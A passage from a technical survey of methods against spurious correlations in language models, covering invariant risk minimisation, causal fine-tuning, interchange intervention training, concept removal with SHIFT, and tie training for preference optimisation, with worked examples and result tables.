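where *k* measures how similar two scores are, for example $k(s,t)=e^{-(s-t)^2}$. The distance is zero when scores from different groups are as similar, on average, as scores from the same group. Suppose a classifier gives every record from one hospital 0.5, and gives half of the records from another 0 and the other half 1. Both hospitals average 0.5, but the squared distance is 1 + 0.684 − 1.558 = 0.126, because the spread differs.

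The overall version of the penalty measures the distance between the group of texts with *Z* = 0 and the group with *Z* = 1. The within-label version measures this distance separately for each label and sums the results. Each training step estimates the penalty on a batch and adds it to the cross-entropy loss with weight λ.

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews in which they had altered common words at random, for instance by changing "the" to "thexxxxx", so that the altered words predicted the rating. The rating causes the text, so the within-label penalty is the right one. With that penalty, switching the altered words changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the overall penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and strong versions also reduced accuracy.

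They then used sentiment as the spurious feature for predicting whether a product belonged to the clothing category. The classifier trained with the overall penalty was more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives than one trained with no penalty. On MultiNLI, the within-label penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, while the overall penalty did not improve it.

However, an invariant model is not always the best one. An enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, and the detail may really help readers. Because sentiment affects the amount of detail, a model that is strictly invariant to sentiment has to ignore the amount of detail, even if it would be useful everywhere.

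### Why independence is not enough

A model can satisfy these independences and still respond to the spurious feature. For example, suppose a model labels a review helpful if it is positive and short, or negative and long. If half of the reviews of each sentiment are long, the model labels half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews helpful. Its predictions are then independent of sentiment, and the MMD is zero. But changing the sentiment of any review without changing its length reverses the prediction.

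Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove a general version of this in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. For a non-constant binary classifier, no set of independences bounds how often its prediction would stay the same when *Z* changes. They also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, only functions that use nothing affected by *Z* are exactly invariant. If sentiment influences every part of a review, only a constant prediction is exactly invariant.

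Veitch and colleagues had already acknowledged that the independences are necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and they reply that the matching penalty did reduce sensitivity in their tests. That is reasonable up to a point, since the task loss doesn't reward a model for combining sentiment and length in such a contrived way. But they had to edit texts to measure the reduction. A pair penalty avoids the gap between independence and invariance by comparing *f*(*x*) with *f*(*x′*) directly, though its effectiveness depends on the quality of the edits.

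### How many environments, and how much tuning?

IRM can also fail to exclude spurious features when there are several of them. Suppose exclamation marks and emoji both go with positive reviews. On one website their average values are 0.9 and 0.5 times the label (which is +1 or −1), and on another they are 0.5 and 0.9 times the label. Each feature's correlation with the label varies between the sites, but the sum of the two features averages 1.4 times the label on both. If the noise is also the same on both sites, the best weight on the sum is the same too, so IRM's constraint allows a model to use the sum. A third site where both averages are 0.9 times the label would rule this out.

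*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, when the features are Gaussian and the input is a linear mixture of them, the best solution to the IRM objective ignores the spurious features only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, some solution that uses the spurious features satisfies the invariance constraint and has a lower loss. Text could easily have more spurious dimensions than a developer has sources of data to use as environments.

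Their result for non-linear models is more pessimistic. They construct a model that matches the ideal invariant one on nearly all the training data and incurs almost no penalty, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in any environment sufficiently unlike the training ones. They don't prove that gradient descent would find such a model. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee only for the linear case, but they report that two environments were often enough in practice.

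The other main objection is empirical. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. Every method had the same network, data augmentation and number of hyperparameter trials, and the study trained 45,900 networks in all. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

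On the coloured digits, IRM's advantage over ordinary training depended on how the researchers chose the settings. When they chose them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used data from the test environment instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Held-out training data still contain the shortcut, so models that use it score higher on them. A developer who cannot sample the new environment may therefore never select the value of λ that works.

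The coloured digits were also the only one of the seven datasets in which a feature's relationship to the label changed between environments. In the others, environments differed mainly in the images themselves, such as photographs and cartoons. The benchmark is strong evidence against expecting a general improvement from IRM, but weaker evidence about whether IRM can remove a known shortcut whose strength varies between environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not claim that the alternatives could never help.

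### Tests on text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested IRM on text under conditions that suit it. The study created shortcuts by inserting words that depended on the label, by inserting words that shared a hidden cause with the label, and by sampling examples selectively. Each shortcut varied in strength between two training environments and reversed in the test. For example, the inserted words matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary training and then with IRM.

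| Source of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases. On data like the training set, it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, so a developer who tuned λ on such data would again tend to reject it. Performance generally improved as the two environments became more different, and the method cannot work if they are identical.

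A more realistic experiment used biographies in which gender correlated with profession. The correlation was 99% in one training environment and 80% in the other, and it was reversed in the test data. IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. On the hardest pair, attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

The last test inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive ones and Adam Sandler usually in negative ones. Ordinary training scored 75.9% on unaltered reviews and 57.4% on reviews where the actor's usual sentiment was the opposite of the review's. IRM with a strong penalty scored 71.6% and 67.1%, so it relied less on the names but was less accurate on unaltered reviews.

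These experiments trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, DistilBERT, which is close to the setting where the theory of IRM is strongest. They do not show what would happen if the whole model were trained. The environments were also designed to expose the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues note that Dranker, He and Belinkov found little benefit in 2021 when they used MultiNLI's existing genres as environments, and more when they built environments where a known bias varied.

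Recent work on generative models takes a similar approach. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) builds environments from groups of problems with the same logical structure, because reasoning datasets do not come grouped this way. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) applies the IRM formulation to editing multimodal models.

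### Causal Fine-Tuning

Causal Fine-Tuning tries to work without labelled environments. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider a hidden factor that links part of the text to the label during fine-tuning, through a link that may later change. For instance, Amazon reviews might be mostly positive in the training data and mostly negative in deployment.

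The method uses the original pretrained model as a substitute for a second environment. It represents each text twice, as $R_0$ in a frozen copy of the pretrained model and as $R_1$ in the copy that fine-tuning updates. It also extracts surface features Φ from the word embeddings. The argument rests on three main assumptions:

- Whatever $R_0$ and $R_1$ have in common comes from a stable component *C*, which causes the label.
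- A distribution shift acts only on a component that affects $R_1$ and not $R_0$.
- Surface features may share a hidden cause with the label, but any effect they have on it goes through *C*.

These assumptions, together with technical conditions that allow *C* to be recovered, make it possible to estimate the label's distribution under an intervention on the text. Yu and colleagues describe them as a guide for designing the loss, not as a literal account of language.

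Training learns *C* by making its estimates from the two representations agree:

$$L_C=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(c\mid r_0)-p(c\mid r_1)\rVert^2-H\big(p(c\mid r_0)\big)-H\big(p(c\mid r_1)\big).$$

The entropy terms *H* discourage the trivial solution in which every text gets the same *C*. The method obtains Φ by averaging the word embeddings in ten segments of the text and passing the result through a small network. A classifier then takes both *C* and Φ. At prediction time, the method pairs each text's *C* with the Φ of other texts in the batch, reshuffling 20 times, and averages the predictions. Matton and colleagues similarly average over edited inputs, but here the substitution happens inside the model.

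To test the method with data source as the confounder, the team inserted strings such as "amazon.xxx" or "yelp.yyy" into reviews. The source matched the label 90% of the time in training and less often in most of the tests. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 reviews per class, holding out a fifth for validation, and measured F1. One of the comparison methods, weight averaging, averages the model's parameters over several points in training.

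| Method | 90% match | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 51.4 | 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 91.3 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 58.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal Fine-Tuning | 90.6 | 80.3 | 70.1 | 59.7 | 49.2 |
| Causal Fine-Tuning, *C* only | 91.1 | 78.9 | 66.8 | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| Causal Fine-Tuning, $R_1$ used twice | 91.2 | 77.9 | 64.4 | 50.9 | 37.2 |

When the correlation reversed, Causal Fine-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by 11.4 points. The last row shows that the gain depends on two different representations. But weight averaging, which involves no causal assumptions, achieved most of that gain. Even the best score at 10% is about what guessing would give on two balanced classes.

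The results also cast doubt on the assumption about what the two representations share. A linear classifier on the frozen model alone scored only 15.3 at 10%, so $R_0$ must already contain the source string. If $R_1$ contains it too, nothing in the loss keeps it out of *C*, which would explain why predictions from *C* alone were worse than guessing.

In a second experiment, where altered common words carried the spurious signal, weight averaging did better than Causal Fine-Tuning. At a 10% match rate, it scored 59.8 on Amazon reviews and 62.9 on Yelp reviews, while Causal Fine-Tuning scored 56.4 and 58.4. When the team made the spurious signal four or eight times stronger, Causal Fine-Tuning scored higher on the Amazon reviews, but by at most 1.3 points at the same match rate. Causal Fine-Tuning's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also disappeared with enough training data on the task they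 examined.

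## Can the intervention be made inside the model?

Causal Fine-Tuning swaps surface features between texts within the model, so nobody has to write edited texts. Other methods change chosen parts of a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

Researchers intervene inside the model mainly because many features are hard to edit in text. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an article about a politician. Even with his name deleted, a classifier could probably still identify him from the rest of the article. Changing a review's topic means rewriting the whole review, and a rewriter tends to change other features too.

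An activation is easier to control because software can set any number in a layer to a chosen value without changing the others in that layer. But it is difficult to know which numbers represent the feature. Changing a set of numbers is an exact intervention on gender, for example, only if those numbers encode gender and nothing else.

### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, train a model so that a chosen set of neurons comes to represent a chosen variable. The developer first writes a small causal model of the task, in the form of a program, and assigns each intermediate variable in it to some of the network's neurons. Each training step then goes as follows:

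1. Run the network on one input, the source, and save the values of the neurons assigned to a variable *V*.
2. Run the network on a second input, the base, but overwrite those neurons with the saved values before the later layers compute the output.
3. Make the same swap in the causal model, taking *V* from the source and everything else from the base.
4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the causal model's output.

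For a network *N* with parameters θ and a causal model *C*, the loss adds up the mismatch over pairs of base *b* and source *s*:

$$L_{\text{int}}=\sum_{b,s}\ell\big(N^{\theta}_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\;C_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

The gradient flows back through both runs, so training also changes how the network computes *V* from the source. If the loss reaches zero on every pair, each swap has the same effect in the network as in the causal model.

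A swap can replace either kind of text edit. If *V* is a spurious feature, the causal model has no arrow from *V* to the output, so the correct answer stays the same after the swap. If *V* is a causal feature, the answer should change whenever the new value implies a different one. Activation consistency training for chat assistants is related to the first case, since it makes activations on a prompt with an added cue match those on the prompt without it.

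### A swap worked by hand

Suppose a guide recommends a restaurant only if both the food and the service are good. Let $x_1$ be 1 for good food and 0 for bad, and let $x_2$ do the same for service. A small network computes

$$h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2,\qquad \text{output}=h_1+h_2-1,$$

and recommends the restaurant if the output is positive. (The weights come from an example by Geiger and colleagues, who use it for a plain logical AND.) The developer has assigned food to $h_1$ and service to $h_2$. The output is 0.05 when both are good and at most −0.45 otherwise, so the network is right on all four possible inputs.

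Suppose the base restaurant has bad food and good service, and the source restaurant has good food and bad service. With the food from the source and the service from the base, both are good, so the causal model recommends the restaurant. The network combines $h_1=0.45$ from the source with $h_2=0.5$ from the base, gets −0.05 and does not recommend it. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 swaps. The network gets 6 of them wrong, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

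It fails because each hidden value contains a little of the other feature, and the network gets above the threshold only with both of those extra 0.05s. Both are present when one restaurant has good food and good service, but one or both can be missing when the food and the service come from different restaurants.

With a logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on this swap raises the two main weights to 0.501 and 0.551 and the constant from −1 to −0.949. It also raises the output weights on $h_1$ and $h_2$ from 1 to about 1.02 and 1.03. The output for the swap rises to 0.13, and all 32 swaps now give the right answer. The two weights of 0.05 do not change. The network no longer needs them, but $h_1$ still contains some information about service, so even a perfect score on swaps does not show that a neuron represents only one feature.

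### What the training achieved

The tests used tasks that put familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations. The task closest to the earlier examples is natural language inference on synthetic sentences. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and assigned one variable, the logical relation between the two verb phrases, to the vector above the first sentence's verb. When that vector was in the sixth layer or later, both ordinary accuracy and accuracy on swaps were close to 100%.

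Training on edited text matched the intervention inside the model on ordinary accuracy. The researchers spliced verb phrases from one example into another and used the causal model to label the results. BERT trained on these scored perfectly on ordinary examples but very low on swaps. A developer who wants only correct answers would not have needed the intervention inside the model here, though in this setting a program could edit and label every sentence.

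In a second task, the input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the others was the answer. The training set left out certain digits in certain positions. Ordinary training scored 99.1% on the training data but 0% on the missing combinations. On those combinations, interchange training scored 93.9% and swapping quarters of the images scored 90.9%. Interchange training scored only 0.09% when it didn't also copy a digit's representation from one position to another, probably because the later layers had then never received the missing combinations.

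The third task was to follow written commands in a grid world. On new combinations involving size, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 65.7%, and adding an objective to predict each variable from its assigned neurons raised it to 74.8%. On movements in a new direction, the corresponding accuracies were 0%, 0.3% and 14.7%.

All three tasks have rules that can be written as a program. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that methods of this family usually require someone to write an algorithm for the behaviour before studying the model, which rules out behaviours that nobody can specify that way. Their method instead requires a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, but they use it to analyse a frozen model, not to train one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025),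 which uses interchange training for patients with type 1 diabetes, notes that results can also depend on which neurons are assigned to each variable. In the digit task, assigning variables to layers near the output did not work at all.

### A swap can succeed for the wrong reason

Researchers also use swaps to look for variables in a model whose weights stay fixed. Distributed alignment search learns a direction in activation space such that swapping activations along it changes the output as a causal model predicts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the success rate of these swaps can be high even when the model does not use the variable, so a high rate is not enough to show that it does.

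Their thought experiment uses a rule that English does not have, under which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". The experiment's language model has one neuron that records the subject's gender (−1 for masculine, +1 for feminine) but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another direction controls the verb, which is plural when the value along that direction is positive.

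Suppose both sentences have a verb value of −0.4, so the model correctly writes "is" for each. The man's activations are then (−1, −0.4) and the woman's are (1, −0.4). With the man as the base and the woman as the source, we swap only the component along the diagonal between the two directions. The two sentences differ by (2, 0), and the projection of that difference onto the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the man's activations gives (0, 0.6). The verb value is now positive, so the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because the diagonal combines a gender direction that the model doesn't use with the direction that controls number.

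Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always produce one if some direction cleanly separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the groups of activations are far enough apart relative to their spread. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar result holds under stricter conditions for pure rotations, the more restricted maps that researchers usually use.

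The first experiment tested the invented gender rule on real models. The team used 400 pairs of sentences to learn a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this gave the subject's gender strong control over the verb. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form over the other form by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the best plain rotation multiplied those odds by about 13.

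The second task is more worrying because it tests a plausible feature. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 gives 91 with a carry, so copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Swapping learned dimensions had this kind of effect at least 96.6% of the time. Yet setting the two learned dimensions to zero lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%.

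The same method could also make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, again with at least 96.6% success. No sensible algorithm for addition uses a carry to add 3. This result is stronger evidence than the removal test, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Another test resembles the problem of spurious features in reviews. Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding." A learned swap made the subject's category, food or entertainment, determine the label, and raised the relative probability of the intended label by a factor of about 37. Llama presumably relies on the adjectives, so a researcher who trusted the swap could wrongly conclude that the model is biased by topic.

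The paper offers checks but no training method that avoids the problem. One check is to remove the supposed feature and see whether ordinary performance suffers. Another is to try to make the same feature control something absurd. A third is to move activations across the learned plane and map the outputs. For genuine subject-verb number agreement, each sentence's activations lay in the region that produced its own verb form. For the two parasitic features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

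These results mean that accuracy on swaps is weak evidence by itself, and that accuracy on unfamiliar combinations matters more. They do not show that interchange training produces parasite features, because the experiments fitted a map to a frozen model, whereas interchange training chooses the neurons in advance and changes the model.

### Training a model to forget a concept

Removing a concept requires a developer to name it, but not to write a program for the whole task. *CausaLM* does this by continuing BERT's pretraining before it learns the final task. A small classifier tries to predict the unwanted concept from BERT's representation, and BERT learns to make that prediction fail. A second classifier predicts a related concept that BERT should keep. The loss for BERT is

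$$L=L_{\text{language}}+L_{\text{keep}}-\lambda L_{\text{forget}},$$

where the first term covers BERT's usual pretraining tasks. The minus sign applies only to BERT. The classifier for the unwanted concept still minimises its own loss, and a step called gradient reversal multiplies its gradient by −λ on the way back into BERT.

The training objective includes a term for the concept to keep because removing the target concept can damage others entangled with it. Feder and colleagues measured how much a person's race affected predictions about mood in sentences built from templates. Changing only the name shifted the predicted probabilities by a total of 0.014 on average. Comparing BERT before and after applying their removal method gave an estimate of 0.046. A method that projects out a concept without protecting others gave 0.591, possibly because it deleted much more than race.

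To test robustness, they trained classifiers on data where the concept strongly correlated with the label and tested them on balanced data. For example, to correlate topic with sentiment, they deleted half of the reviews in two of the four combinations of topic and sentiment. The middle column of accuracies is for BERT with extra pretraining on the same texts but no concept removal.

| Concept | Task | Original BERT | Extra pretraining | Concept removed |
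|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Sentiment | 75.0 | 74.4 | 79.3 |
| Topic | Sentiment | 58.4 | 56.4 | 74.2 |
| Gender | Mood | 92.4 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| Race | Mood | 92.2 | 91.9 | 97.0 |

Extra pretraining alone did not help, so the gains come from the removal. The size of the gain for topics is harder to trust because the starting point of 58.4% is far below what BERT reached on film reviews in the 2019 study.

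The removal was also incomplete. Classifiers could predict gender and adjectives from the new representation only slightly better than chance, but they did better on race and topic. The method can also only delete a concept, so it cannot produce the representation that a sentence about a woman would have had if it were about a man, which a counterfactual requires.

### Letting a person choose what to remove

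*CausaLM* still needs labels for the unwanted concept. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, a method that doesn't need those labels or require anyone to name the concept in advance. A person inspects the features a classifier uses and decides which to remove.

Individual neurons are poor material for this, because most respond to several unrelated things. SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

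$$x=b+\sum_i f_i v_i+\varepsilon.$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a feature, $f_i$ is its strength in the current text (usually zero), *b* is a constant, and ε is the part the autoencoder misses. Here ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

SHIFT next finds the features that the classifier relies on. A feature's exact effect is the change in the loss when its strength is set to zero. Computing this for each feature separately would be slow, so SHIFT approximates it by multiplying the loss's slope by the change in strength. If a feature has strength 2 and the slope is −0.3, removing it should raise the loss by about −0.3 × (0 − 2) = 0.6. To improve the estimate, the researchers averaged the slopes at ten points between the original strength and zero.

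The researchers tested SHIFT on a linear classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training set contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Invariant risk minimisation would not work on this data, because the correlation never varies. The analysis found 67 influential features. For each one, the researchers read the texts that activated it most and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the features to be irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero.

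The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched the person's profession, the percentage that matched the label associated with their gender in training, and the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
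| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT beat concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by its similarity to a list of concepts. With retraining, SHIFT came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data. The worst-performing group also did better when people chose the features than when the same number were chosen automatically using gender labels.

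The people who judged the features supplied the information missing from the biased data. They had built the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut, so the test does not show how well someone would do with an unfamiliar shortcut. It also covers only one pair of professions and one small model.

### Removing a concept before the model relies on it

Retraining after removal can matter a great deal when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly. If the spurious feature in the earlier two-feature example equals the label exactly, while the causal feature still equals the label plus noise, least squares gives the spurious feature a weight of 1 and the causal feature no weight. Removing the spurious feature after training then leaves a classifier that always outputs zero. If the spurious feature is absent during training, the causal feature gets a weight of 1/2 and the classifier is 84%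 accurate.

Real training seldom reaches this extreme. SHIFT's classifier must have learned something about profession, because it still scored 88.5% after the gender features were removed. Retraining then raised the score by 4.6 points.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method, removes the unwanted concept from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to lower its loss without using that concept.

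Any such block has to cover every activation that reveals the concept. If other activations still reveal gender, and gender still predicts every label, training will make the model rely on those activations instead. This does not seem to have happened with SHIFT, where predictions matched gender 54.0% of the time before retraining on the same biased biographies and 52.0% afterward.

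## Why does preference optimisation learn spurious features, and can ties prevent it?

Researchers developed most of the methods so far for classifiers, which learn from texts that each have a correct label. In preference training, the model learns from the difference between two responses, and a spurious feature can gain weight when preferred responses tend to have more of it than rejected ones. For example, if raters choose hotels that are cheap and close to the station, and those hotels happen to have larger lobbies, the model can learn to favour large lobbies.

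Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out how much weight DPO gives a spurious feature. They also propose tie training, a remedy that changes only the data. It adds pairs of equally good responses and picks the winner of each pair by coin flip.

### The weights that DPO settles on

The analysis describes each response by a list of features, some causal and some spurious. It assumes a log-linear policy, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. Let Δ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let θ be the change in the weights since the start of training. The DPO loss on a pair is then −log σ(βθ·Δ), the loss for logistic regression on feature differences, where βθ·Δ is the margin by which the model favours the winner.

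The gradient of this loss is −β(1 − σ(βθ·Δ))Δ. Near the starting policy the margins are small, and 1 − σ(*z*) is close to 1/2 − *z*/4. (The error is below 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1.) Averaging over all pairs gives

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\theta,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta],\quad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^{\top}],$$

and training settles where this is zero:

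$$\Sigma\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

Suppose β = 2 and there is one feature of each kind. Winners exceed losers by an average of 0.05 on the causal feature and 0.04 on the spurious one. Each squared difference averages 1, and the product of the two differences averages 0.5. The equations are

$$\theta_c+0.5\,\theta_s=0.05,\qquad 0.5\,\theta_c+\theta_s=0.04,$$

so the causal weight is 0.040 and the spurious weight is 0.020. The first gradient step gives the spurious feature 80% as much weight as the causal one, and later steps reduce this only to 50%.

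Solving for the spurious weight gives (μₛ − 0.5μ_c)/0.75, so it depends on the spurious feature's mean difference and on its correlation with the causal feature. Moya and colleagues call the effect of the correlation leakage. Leakage can produce a nonzero spurious weight even when winners and losers have the same amount of the spurious feature on average. With μₛ = 0, the causal weight in this example would be 0.067 and the spurious weight would be −0.033, so the model would give responses lower scores for having the spurious feature.

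The two effects cancel when μₛ is exactly 0.025. Under the theorem, spurious weights are therefore only "generically" non-zero, meaning in all but a set of cases with measure zero. These exceptions include the important case where raters respond only to the causal feature. A spurious feature that rises by half a unit on average for each unit of the causal feature then has half the causal feature's mean difference, which is 0.025 here. More generally, if the raters' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on the causal features alone, and the policy has access to exactly those features, the full DPO loss is lowest when the spurious weights are zero.

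So the model learns a spurious feature that correlates with quality only if the feature also helps predict the raters' choices once the model has used the causal features. This can happen because raters like the spurious feature, or because the model's causal features measure quality imperfectly. Both seem likely in real preference data. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues made a similar argument about measurement noise in text classifiers.

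### Why more comparisons do not help

The equilibrium formula contains only averages over the training distribution, so adding pairs from the same distribution does not change the solution. Moya and colleagues therefore split the excess loss in deployment into estimation error and error due to distribution shift. The bound on the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of pairs, apart from a small bias due to regularisation, but more pairs do not reduce the error due to distribution shift.

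In the worked example, the average margin in training is 2 × (0.040 × 0.05 + 0.020 × 0.04) = 0.0056. If the spurious difference reverses in deployment, from 0.04 to −0.04, the average margin falls to 0.0024. If the spurious difference stays the same, the spurious weight does no harm.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- The features divide cleanly into causal and spurious ones, and the policy is log-linear in them.
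- Changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed would not change the raters' preferences.
- Training stays close to the starting policy, so that margins are small.
- No feature difference is an exact combination of the others.

The formula uses only μ and Σ, so it also applies when raters do respond to the spurious feature. The resulting weight is a mistake only under the second assumption. The analysis also covers reward models, since their usual loss is the same logistic regression with β = 1 and a starting weight of zero.

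### What a balanced tie does

A tie pairs two responses of equal quality that differ in a spurious feature, and each is equally likely to be labelled the winner. Suppose the model favours one of them by a margin of 1. The DPO loss is 0.31 if that response is labelled the winner and 1.31 if the other is, for an average of 0.81. With no margin, the loss is 0.69 either way. A margin increases the loss when the label disagrees with it by more than it reduces the loss when the label agrees, so the average loss is lowest when the margin is zero.

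For a small margin *m*, the average loss is about 0.69 + *m*²/8. Balanced ties therefore work much like the pair penalties in classifier training, but they need no new loss term because they can enter the dataset as ordinary preference pairs.

The two responses have the same causal features, so the margin on a tie depends only on the spurious weights. The coin flip makes the average feature difference zero, so ties don't push those weights in a particular direction either. Ties affect the equilibrium only by adding to the spurious part of Σ. In geometric terms, they add curvature along spurious directions: the loss rises more steeply as the spurious weights move away from zero, while its shape along the causal directions stays the same. If a fraction α of the pairs are ordinary comparisons and the rest are ties, the equilibrium becomes

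$$\Big[\Sigma+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\Big]\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

With 25% ties, the factor in front of $\Sigma_{\text{tie}}$ is 1/3. The spurious entry of the matrix then rises from 1 to 1.33 if the squared spurious difference averages 1 across the tied pairs, and to 2.33 if it averages 4.

| Training data | Causal weight | Spurious weight | Average margin in training | Average margin after reversal |
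|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.0056 | 0.0024 |
| 25% ties, squared difference 1 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.0054 | 0.0032 |
| 25% ties, squared difference 4 | 0.046 | 0.007 | 0.0052 | 0.0041 |

Ties with a larger spurious contrast do more to prevent spurious learning, and the training margin hardly falls. The causal weight rises towards 0.05, the value it would have without the spurious feature. Moya and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with five causal and five spurious features, where ties removed about 80% of the gap between the learned causal weights and those learned without spurious features.

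The coin has to be fair, because if the shorter response won every tie, the model would learn from the ties to prefer short responses. With a fair coin, adding ties always shrinks the weight on a single spurious feature, as in the example. If there are several spurious features, the proof also requires a stability condition, namely that adding ties does not strengthen the combined push towards them.

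### From linear models to hotel recommendations

In simulations with linear models, the formula predicted the learned spurious weights well when margins were below about 1. With larger margins, it could underestimate them, but correcting for the flattening of the logistic curve restored the fit.

In one simulation, raters responded only to the causal features. The spurious weights rose early in training and then drifted down, but after 15,000 steps they were still above the predicted level. This fits the exception described earlier, where the best solution has no spurious weight but training may take a long time to reach it.

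In the neural-network experiment, Moya and colleagues generated responses with a hidden quality and gave each one causal and spurious features that depended on that quality. They hid the features from the model by passing them all through a fixed random network. The model, a second network, then learned to score responses from the first network's output. The main test was adversarial accuracy, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly when the spurious correlation is reversed.

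Without ties, adversarial accuracy stayed near 25% as the number of training pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, adversarial accuracy reached about 70%, although ties made little visible difference in the smallest datasets. The accuracy gap between pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality and pairs where they opposed it fell from about 70 points to 45, so much of the reliance on those features remained.

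This setting favoured the shortcut. One spurious feature recorded quality with a noise level of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the causal features. A model that used the shortcut predicted the training labels better, and in theory more data won't help under that condition.

The language-model experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 comparisons between invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees, did not affect quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in the training data. The test sets kept this correlation, removed it or reversed it.

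Ties, which paired two hotels of nearly equal quality, made up 30% of the data for the tie-trained models. In an informative tie, one hotel, chosen at random, received the best values of all seven spurious details and the other received the worst. In an uninformative tie, the details followed the small remaining difference in quality. In the mixed conditions, only 10% or 25% of the ties were informative. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

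| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| Uninformative ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| 10% of ties informative | 90.8 | 84.1 | 81.7 |
| 25% of ties informative | 89.4 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Informative ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

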